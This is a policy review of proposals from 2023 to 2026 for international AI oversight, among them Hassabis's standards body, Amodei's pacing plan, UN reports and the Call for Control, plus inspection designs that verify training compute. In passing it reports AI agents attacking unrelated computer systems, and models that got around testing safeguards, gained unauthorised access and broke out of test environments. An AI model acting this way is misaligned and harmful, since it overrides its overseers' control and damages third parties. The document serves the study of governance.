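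In October 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that governments begin with a body like the IPCC, then add one like CERN for AI safety research and perhaps, one day, one like the IAEA to audit AI systems.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026), Hassabis proposed starting with one American institution, a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms fund and a federal regulator supervises. The AI industry would probably provide most of its funding. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

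Hassabis describes the trigger, a capability threshold, in more detail than OpenAI did. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above set levels on a group of benchmarks, or standard tests of what AI can do. The body would choose the benchmarks and replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter at first. Initially, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. This requirement could apply to open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers.

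Developers would help write the first tests, so they would know a good deal about them in advance. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, to keep companies from training their models to pass them.

Hassabis only hopes for international agreement, writing that the American effort would "ideally" spur other countries to reach a consensus on the most serious risks. ITPro found it unclear why foreign companies would submit to US approval, since the only incentive he offers is access to the American market. That incentive is strong for companies that sell to Americans but weak for those that mainly serve their own country or a foreign army.

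The plan quickly attracted support. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among those who endorsed it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note reports that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same model. Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

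### Amodei on pacing and China

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Amodei took up the word that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps:

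1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

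The third step is international and involves talks between governments rather than an agency. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that, before China agrees to anything, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If the lead were six months, for example, American companies could slow down by six months in total.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims are in tension, because the controls are meant to keep China behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Bauschard adds that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before that lead became permanent.

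Most of the November essay concerns a separate plan for national legislation. The legislation would require developers to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Congress could pass this legislation without another country's consent. The evaluators might make it easier for China to believe an American promise to slow down, but they would reveal nothing about Chinese laboratories unless China admitted evaluators too.

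Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded favourably to the September essay within a day. The replies quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) endorse pacing or the general direction, and none mentions China.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that these calls would protect the companies making them. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because he wants government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted. Axios points out that the three largest developers have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

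Export controls are another case where safety and commercial advantage coincide. Anthropic has urged policymakers to tighten controls on advanced computing power for Chinese laboratories. It presents the controls as a way for democracies to keep their lead, and they would also hold back some of its competitors.

The companies can reply that the rules would apply mainly to them. The proposals from OpenAI in 2023 and Hassabis in 2026 both exempted developers below the frontier, so a small firm would have to comply only once its models were among the most capable. This answers part of the objection, but a start-up or open-source project that caught up would then have to follow rules its larger rivals had helped to write.

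The companies can also point to money they have given up. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a US Senate committee that the company had barred customers anywhere in the world if firms based in China or other restricted regions owned a majority of them. Chhabra (2025) called Anthropic the only frontier company to do so. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf, who thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, replies that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's own share sale. These sacrifices are evidence that the companies do not simply maximise revenue, but don't show that they would write fair rules for others.

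The record on voluntary promises is a stronger reason for caution. In August 2025, 63 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which called on Google DeepMind to honour safety commitments it had already made. Karpf is similarly worried about evaluators inside companies. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but the law requires banks to admit supervisors. Karpf expects that evaluators without legal backing will either take much better-paid jobs at the companies they check or be outmatched by them.

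Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the offer "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it if governments and civil society take part in setting the standards and the resulting framework is enforceable. The article, published by a think tank whose donors include Google and Meta, also asks for standards on how the companies treat competitors, including access to computing power. It warns that a purely technical process would solve the companies' problem of differing national rules while letting governments merely appear to act.

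Hassabis's plan would meet the second condition inside the United States if testing became compulsory, though it reserves no board seats for civil society. Altman's forum has leverage over countries that want American models, but it would depend on the US government to stop an American company from breaking the standards at home.

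## Calls and studies from the United Nations and heads of government

Only states can found an international AI agency. From June 2023, UN officials and heads of government took up the idea in speeches, an official study and a joint appeal by the leaders of 20 countries.

### What Guterres supported in 2023

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's founders published their proposal, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave cautious support to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He told a press conference in New York that he "would be favorable to the idea", VOA reported. According to Global News, he found the model interesting but added that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

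The headline of Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) is firmer than what the UN Secretary-General said. His remarks, as quoted in press reports, do not specify the proposed watchdog's powers, trigger or members. In the same answer, he announced that he would appoint a high-level advisory body to prepare possible initiatives, which he could do on his own authority.

Guterres returned to the subject on 18 July 2023, when Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI. IISD records that he now gave three possible models: the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC.

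This was vaguer than his June statement. Of the three models, only the IAEA inspects facilities, so a government could agree with all of Guterres's remarks to the Council and still want a body that didn't inspect data centres. He did say the entity should run internationally agreed systems of monitoring and governance, which is more than the IPCC does, but he left states to decide what it would monitor.

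Britain hoped to host an international AI agency. On the day of Guterres's press conference, Rishi Sunak told an audience at London Tech Week that he wanted to make the country the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Press reports earlier that month had said he would seek American support for a London watchdog modelled on the IAEA. In his speech, Sunak did not explain what a regulator could do or which countries would accept its authority. He was more definite about a summit on AI safety, which Britain held that November.

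### The advisory body's two reports

Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, universities, companies and civil society. They included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and academics from China.

The members published an interim report that December. They chose not to propose an institution yet, and asked first what work international governance would have to do. They identified seven functions:

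1. Regularly assess where AI is heading and what that implies.
2. Make the rules of different countries and regions compatible, and base them on international norms.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Cooperate on talent, computing power, data and open-source models.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
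7. Hold those involved to account for complying with agreed norms.

The last two are the closest to the work of an inspecting agency. The members wrote that they could not rule out that legally binding norms and enforcement might be needed at the global level. This left open the possibility of an agency, and the body had nine months to decide whether to recommend one.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, published in September 2024, has a section headed "An international AI agency?", but does not include an agency among its seven recommendations. The body's members gave two main reasons. They thought large international institutions were hard to build in practice, so they preferred a network of existing bodies with light support from the UN. They also said they did not know whether the hopeful or the alarming predictions about AI were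 more likely to come true, and they concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, said that states might need to consider a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". These powers went further than anything Guterres had said in 2023. But the report did not specify what level of risk would meet this condition or who would announce that AI had reached it, so a government that opposed an agency could keep saying that it was too early to create one.

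The members recommended measures to fill three gaps, in representation, coordination and implementation. The gap in representation was the easiest to measure. They looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. They recommended:

- an *international scientific panel* to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
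- a *policy dialogue* between governments and other interested parties, twice a year
- an *AI standards exchange* to keep track of technical standards and find gaps in them
- a *capacity development network* to link training centres and give researchers access to expertise and computing power
- a *global fund for AI* to help countries that could not afford these things
- a *global AI data framework* with common principles for managing and exchanging training data
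- a small *AI office* in the UN Secretariat to connect the rest.

Most of these recommendations serve the first five functions listed in the interim report. The panel could warn of a danger, and participants in the dialogue could discuss the warning, but no one in the scheme could require developers to let their systems be tested. The recommendations offered more than an inspectorate would to the 118 countries left out of other initiatives, since few of those countries had frontier developers to inspect and many lacked computing power.

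In a video message published as *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recalled the worry that a small group of companies and countries held most of the power over AI. The report's seven recommendations would give other countries more knowledge and a place to speak, but little control over that group. UN members have since set up the scientific panel and policy dialogue that the report recommended.

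### The Call for Control

A group of governments asked for more two years later, on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a one-page statement at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), available on the Finnish president's website, begins with recent events in which capable AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

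The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, which should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

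The signatories address their request for mandatory testing to the companies themselves and do not mention legislation, which is odd because testing is mandatory only if somebody can compel it. Testing before deployment would also come too late for some of the events that worried them, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, which happens before its developer has released it.

In their last request, the signatories ask UN member states to start from existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an agency that could set standards, "enable verification", and call governments together once an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

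Each of these powers is weaker than it may sound. An institution can set standards that nobody has to follow. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors, or it could mean approving methods that governments use on each other or on their own companies. The power to convene states only brings governments together to discuss a model that crosses the threshold. There would be no agreed consequence for the developer, which would not have to stop work during the discussions.

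Even so, such a meeting could be valuable. Governments often learn about a new capability from a company's announcement, at different times and in different detail. A fixed rule for convening would spare them an argument over whether to meet, at a moment when some might want to delay. For the rule to work, someone must choose the threshold, test models against it, and learn the result from a developer who may prefer to keep it quiet. The signatories do not specify how any of this would be done. A government's secret military project would be the hardest case, since other governments could learn of it only through verification.

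In the Finnish press release, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb encourages UN members to act so that the world has international bodies that can set standards, monitor their verification and convene states. This is stronger than the text the leaders signed, which asks members only to explore the idea. In the same release, Støre says that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of it.

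Some news reports further strengthened the wording of the call. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), which relies on Al Jazeera, describes a body that would "set and enforce standards", but the word "enforce" does not appear in the published text.

### Who signed it

Counts of the signatories differ, partly because some sources count leaders and others count countries. The list at launch has 22 names. Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries and the Commission. The next day, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) gave it as "over 20 leaders". The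 statement was open to further endorsements, so the number could change after launch.

The 20 signatory countries include rich democracies such as Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia, but also Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed for their countries.

The signatories at launch included none of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). The signatories could found an institution among themselves, but it would have few frontier developers to oversee unless it could influence companies abroad.

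The signatories have some means of putting pressure on Washington. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the EU is a market that American AI companies want to keep. The Call does not mention withholding either. Doing so would be a much bigger step than signing a page of principles, and several signatories rely on the United States for their defence.

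Emmanuel Macron, whose country did not sign at launch, published a separate text in November 2026, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), with both political and company signatories. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, though the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among its signatories. He argued that companies should have to agree to the call's principles before they could enter a market, which would let governments penalise companies without creating a new agency.

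### A framework within a year

Guterres made his last major request on AI at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, five weeks before the end of his term. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's UN high-level week, compared with three in 2017.

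In Bridgetown, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. A UN News report, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), lists what it would include:

- safety measures that countries adopt in common
- compatible methods of testing
- clearly stated standards and safeguards
- a minimum of transparency
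- independent checks on advanced models, and oversight of them
- help for every country in carrying all this out.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

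The next day he took the request to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and "credible and independent oversight". He added that the companies must be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had been.

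In those industries, mostly national regulators hold manufacturers to account. Guterres's comparison would therefore fit a system in which each country supervises its own developers under common standards and an international body checks the countries, as ICAO does in aviation. It would also fit an international body that supervised developers directly. He did not ask for an agency in the remarks these outlets report, and "independent oversight" does not specify who would carry it out.

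A year is very little time to agree on an AI framework. In July 2023, Guterres recommended that states conclude a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still urging them to start negotiating it. States might agree on the AI framework faster if it were not legally binding, and they could build on the new scientific panel and dialogue. But the deadline is November 2027, almost eleven months after Guterres leaves office.

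Smaller countries at the summit had more immediate concerns. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale. A buyer can ask for such a clause without a treaty, but a small country has little bargaining power, and cutting off its own access would not stop an agent attacking from abroad.

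The summit's participants also asked for regional pools of chips to help with computing power. According to Mottley, they urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call for Control. As Xinhua describes it, the summit's own Call to Action is mainly an appeal for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest in the global South. Countries that want oversight and countries that want access met at the summit but had not yet agreed what each would give the other.

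### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

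Incident disclosure and independent checks also appear in the Call for Control. The British plan differs mainly in being addressed to the G20, where Britain would be negotiating with the United States and China, the two countries whose absence most weakens the Call. Either country can hold out for weaker wording, since G20 leaders normally adopt statements by consensus. Somebody would also need to carry out the independent checks, and Britain has not proposed a new institution to do this, unlike in 2023, when Sunak seemed to propose one.

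The British and Norwegian efforts could support each other. On 12 November, ministers from both countries signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which undertook to explore how their initiatives could reinforce cooperation in multilateral forums. They also planned closer work between Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart on testing and evaluation. The statement creates no legal obligations and mentions neither the Call nor the Compact. It would be natural for the G20 to agree principles and a smaller group of willing states to design the institution, but neither government has announced such a plan.

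### Guterres's successor

A Secretary-General cannot create an agency but can do a lot to advance the idea. Guterres appointed the body whose recommendations led to the scientific panel, co-hosted a summit and brought frontier AI to the Security Council. A successor who disliked the idea could let the work lapse.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA and a candidate for UN Secretary-General, has reportedly opposed global control of AI. His opposition is awkward for supporters of an "IAEA for AI" because he runs the agency they want to copy and knows how much its inspections depend on states' consent. But "global control" could mean a UN body that licenses every frontier model or one that only checks what governments report, and someone could reject the first and still accept the second.

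### How precise the texts became

The 2026 texts describe what an institution would do in much more detail than the 2023 statements. In June 2023, Guterres offered a comparison with the IAEA, and in July he offered a choice of three comparisons. The Call for Control instead names functions and uses a capability threshold as the trigger, whereas OpenAI's founders had left open whether to use capability or computing power. It also includes steps for companies to take before any institution exists. Guterres's framework of November 2026 has a list of contents and a deadline, which his earlier statements lacked.

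The texts are less definite about what powers an agency would have. A proposal for a body like the IAEA implies inspectors, a board that can find a state in breach, and a route to the Security Council. The leaders who signed the Call dropped the comparison and did not list those powers separately. Guterres moved from an "agency" in June 2023 to an "entity" in July, and by November 2026 he was asking for a "framework", which could be a document with no staff. Some of this vagueness may be tactical, since a government can agree to explore an institution without having to defend foreign inspectors to a domestic audience.

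In 2024, the advisory body's members said that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the Call of 2026, leaders of 20 countries cited AI systems that had broken into real-world systems and asked the UN's members to explore such an institution. The leaders did not say that the advisory body's condition had been met. A capability threshold could make that condition testable, but governments would have to agree on which capabilities matter, what score crosses the threshold, and who may run the test.

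## Blueprints for setting standards and inspecting developers

The leaders who signed the Call for Control did not work out how an international institution would operate, but researchers had been trying to since 2023. Some began with the tasks that need international cooperation, and others designed agencies that could send inspectors into data centres.

### From functions to institutions

Before choosing an institution to copy, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues asked what work had to be done internationally (*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, 2023). The eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies an international regime would affect most. The group argued that a country can regulate its own developers well and still suffer an accident or attack involving a model built abroad. Governments may also regulate too lightly for fear of falling behind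 their rivals.

Ho and colleagues listed eight functions. Four concern research and access: supporting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI, and helping people use it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped the functions that seemed to belong together into four possible bodies. They did not decide whether these should be new organisations or parts of existing ones.

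A *Commission on Frontier AI* would bring experts together to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the IPCC does for climate change. Ho and colleagues worried that there was too little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess, whereas the most recent IPCC report had drawn on 14,000 papers. Governments might also press the experts to reach convenient conclusions. A broad membership would make the commission more legitimate but could make it harder for the experts to agree. Ho and colleagues still thought a commission worthwhile in most circumstances, though a less formal panel might keep up with AI better.

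A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquired or built advanced AI for countries the market serves badly. One model is Gavi, a similar partnership that supplies vaccines. But access to AI does little for a country that lacks the infrastructure and skills to use it. Systems powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous, so the partnership might have to exclude some states.

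An *AI Safety Project*, modelled on CERN, would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models, so that they could find ways to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Companies might refuse to give this access, because a researcher with enough of it could copy a model. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems, where their work may be most useful.

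### The Governance Organization

The *Advanced AI Governance Organization* is the closest of the four to an inspecting agency. It would set international standards, help governments put them into practice, and "possibly" monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues described monitoring at three levels of intrusiveness:

- Countries or developers report on themselves, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement.
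- The organisation checks whether each country has good rules and enforces them, as the FATF and ICAO do.
- The organisation looks for large data centres and inspects them, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities.

They did not choose a level, and warned that more intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on.

Ho and colleagues expected international standards to be slow to set, so they thought the organisation might need help from faster expert bodies, and a small group of leading AI states might have to deal with urgent risks first. They also expected difficulty in deciding what to cover, because billions of people already use AI and the frontier keeps moving.

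The hardest problem is giving states a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggested offering financial and technical help, access to computing power, and access to advanced AI, possibly from the Collaborative. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified. The offer of advanced AI is weaker than it looks because it may depend on the Collaborative, and Ho and colleagues thought it unclear whether the Collaborative could share powerful systems safely. It would also give the United States and China little reason to join, since they have their own advanced AI. An import ban is more promising because it would mainly affect countries that export AI, whose membership matters most.

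A treaty that limited what states themselves could build would be even harder. Each state might suspect the others of cheating and fear that inspectors would pass its secrets to an adversary. Ho and colleagues hoped that automated monitoring could check large training runs without exposing secrets, but noted that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for biological weapons.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

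In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield chose the most intrusive kind of monitoring as a long-term goal. The proposed International AI Agency (IAIA) would check companies and data centres as well as certify countries' rules, whereas the 2023 IAIO would concentrate on certifying countries.

The scheme uses computing power to identify the projects that matter. Because developers often discover dangerous capabilities only after training, Belfield sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would rise over time so that it covered only a few systems. He expects the rules to affect five to ten companies. Frontier projects would be hard to hide because, if past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

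National regulators would carry out most of the oversight. Companies would have to tell them about planned frontier training runs, large data centres and cloud computing jobs, the security of their models, and the results of safety tests. As AI became more dangerous, regulators could demand more. For example, they might require companies to get permission for a training run rather than only give notice of it, and might use the results of independent tests to decide whether a company could release a model.

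This foundation has weakened since Belfield wrote. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that created the American reporting rules. Other countries have not filled the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only nine dedicated AI regulators and no rule assigning any of them to monitor a prohibition.

The agency would set standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI. It would grow out of the national AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, and the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The institutes would first compare test results and methods, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then check that companies had published what they promised, begin remote monitoring, and finally try out inspections. Belfield thought this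 could take decades, and pointed out that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model inspection agreement. The slow start makes the agency easier to accept, but the agency might not be able to inspect anyone until long after the models that prompted its creation appeared.

A *Secure Chips Agreement* would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards. Only a few countries would need to take part, because many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

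He also proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to train frontier models. If it went well, chip makers might sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or exclusively, and other frontier projects would join it. The agency could oversee the partnership and make sure companies licensed to use its models did not copy them.

The three institutions complement one another, but they give the agency little leverage over the United States, which would lead the partnership and is essential to the chip supply. Belfield doubts that allies could withhold their own chips and machinery to secure a place in an American project, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. For the same reason, they would probably not punish the United States for breaking the agency's rules.

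China is the other difficulty. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls, and fears of espionage. He argues that the chip agreement would still be an improvement for China, since a country could regain access to chips by proving it met the standards. But China would then have to admit inspectors from an agency in which it had no vote.

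### One data centre, from report to penalty

Belfield offers his scheme as a contribution to a debate, and it leaves open many questions that a treaty would have to settle. The easiest way to find them is to follow one hypothetical data centre through the scheme.

Suppose a company in a member country orders 50,000 advanced chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The seller enters the sale in an international registry that records who owns each chip. The country can import the chips because it meets the agency's standards. Belfield does not say how many chips count as a "large quantity", so it is unclear whether a smaller order would need the same clearance.

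The company reports its new data centre to the national regulator. Belfield gives no minimum size for this duty either.

At full speed, the data centre would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. A company planning a longer run must notify the regulator first and, in later versions of the scheme, submit a risk assessment or get approval. The scheme does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify who would raise the compute threshold as AI advances.

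Suppose the company declares a ten-day run, well below the threshold, and secretly keeps going. Auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with undeclared training may fail to answer in time. Member states could let the agency send these challenges remotely. Chips also fail for innocent reasons, and Belfield does not specify how many late answers would justify suspicion, or whether the agency would see the results that national auditors collect. The company would cross the threshold 13 days after its declared run was due to end, which leaves little time to investigate.

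Belfield suggests that when the agency asks to inspect, inspectors might protect trade secrets by examining only a random sample of chips or racks for tampering. This could expose the cheating, but the inspectors would learn little about the model. He doesn't settle whether the country may refuse, how much notice it gets, or who chooses the inspectors. By comparison, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours once the treaty's council approves the inspection by consensus, up to 20 times a year.

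Under Belfield's proposal, if inspectors find tampered chips, the national regulator should halt the training run and may penalise the company. Other countries can act only after the agency finds that the company's country no longer meets its standards. Belfield has the agency certify each country's rules, but does not specify who within it would withdraw a certificate, what proof they would need, or whether the country could appeal. He also does not address whether one company's cheating should count against a country whose regulator responded promptly.

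If the decision goes against the country, the members of the chip agreement stop selling it advanced chips until it complies. Belfield expects this to hurt, because companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive. But the 50,000 installed chips would keep working, and if the regulator did not stop the run, the company could finish its model. Chips that slow down or stop unless their licence is regularly renewed would allow a faster penalty. Belfield mentions such chips as a way to deal with smuggling, but doesn't give the agency control over the licences.

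### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield answers three common objections to the comparison with the IAEA. One, which Nabil also raised, is that states do not agree about the danger of frontier AI as they did about the nuclear danger. Belfield replies that the leading states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing will provide evidence of, for example, how much each model would help someone make a biological weapon.

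Testing can narrow disagreements about what models can do, and the leaders who signed the Call for Control in 2026 cited actual incidents. But states can agree about a danger and still refuse international control. Few governments doubted the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, yet the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* repeats the explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Whatever the tests find, China could easily see the same motive behind an agency of US allies that controls access to chips.

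A second objection, still common, is that AI is software, which is much harder to control than uranium. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at a Russian diplomatic academy, called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible but training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy, which inspectors can monitor.

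This is his best reply, and later work supports it. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* found that checking compliance with rules on data centres could be possible within a few years, with serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as already usable, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

However, the reply covers only the training of the largest models, and a compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous projects as training costs fall. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years, partly because algorithms improve. Belfield's plan to raise the threshold would make it miss even more. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers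 could spread training over many sites.

Inspectors would also find it harder to judge a model than to count chips. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a nuclear inspector can measure material without being as capable as the people being inspected, but that someone checking an AI system's capabilities may need to be. Data centre inspections also cannot recall a model once its developer has released it for download.

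The third objection is that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments consider it very successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. This fairly defends the IAEA as a monitor, but critics are often more concerned about what happens after it detects a violation. Akash Wasil argued in Lawfare in 2024 that anyone proposing an IAEA for AI must account for the difficulties that the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate had over Iran, Syria and Russia. The IAEA also has 178 member states by Belfield's count, including all the major nuclear powers, so its success is weak evidence for an agency that would probably exclude China.

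Other critics raise problems that these replies do not address. The 2025 review of 43 works on the nuclear analogy finds that they often mention the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. Belfield's scheme is fairly well suited to dealing with private companies, because so few can afford frontier training, but poorly suited to rapid development, because each stage depends on governments agreeing on the previous one.

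The review defends the analogy on different grounds. Even if AI and nuclear technology are very different, nuclear history can give researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, show them which plans failed, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These are reasons to study the IAEA, but creating an agency that copied it could still be a mistake.

### Inspection designs from 2026

Several designs published in 2026 fill gaps in Belfield's scheme, particularly on who can order an inspection and what happens afterwards.

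Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which works closely with industry. A global network would monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud use, and data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, as well as any site where the network found something unusual or a member state requested an inspection.

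The most useful part of the design is that sufficiently unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. Past treaties required such an accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that no state makes one when the suspect has a powerful protector. But states would still have to agree on what counts as unusual, and a government could still refuse to let inspectors in.

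Andersson Sundén and colleagues based the design on 99 verification arrangements in arms control treaties. States almost always inspect each other in two-party treaties, but an international body does the inspecting in 47.4 per cent of arrangements in treaties with more parties. They call this a strong precedent for international AI inspectors, though states still inspect each other in slightly more than half of these arrangements. *Who watches the watchers what arms control history tells us* adds that agreements with more members tended to give members more say but weaker inspection powers. A global AI agency might therefore have to choose between wide membership and strong inspection powers.

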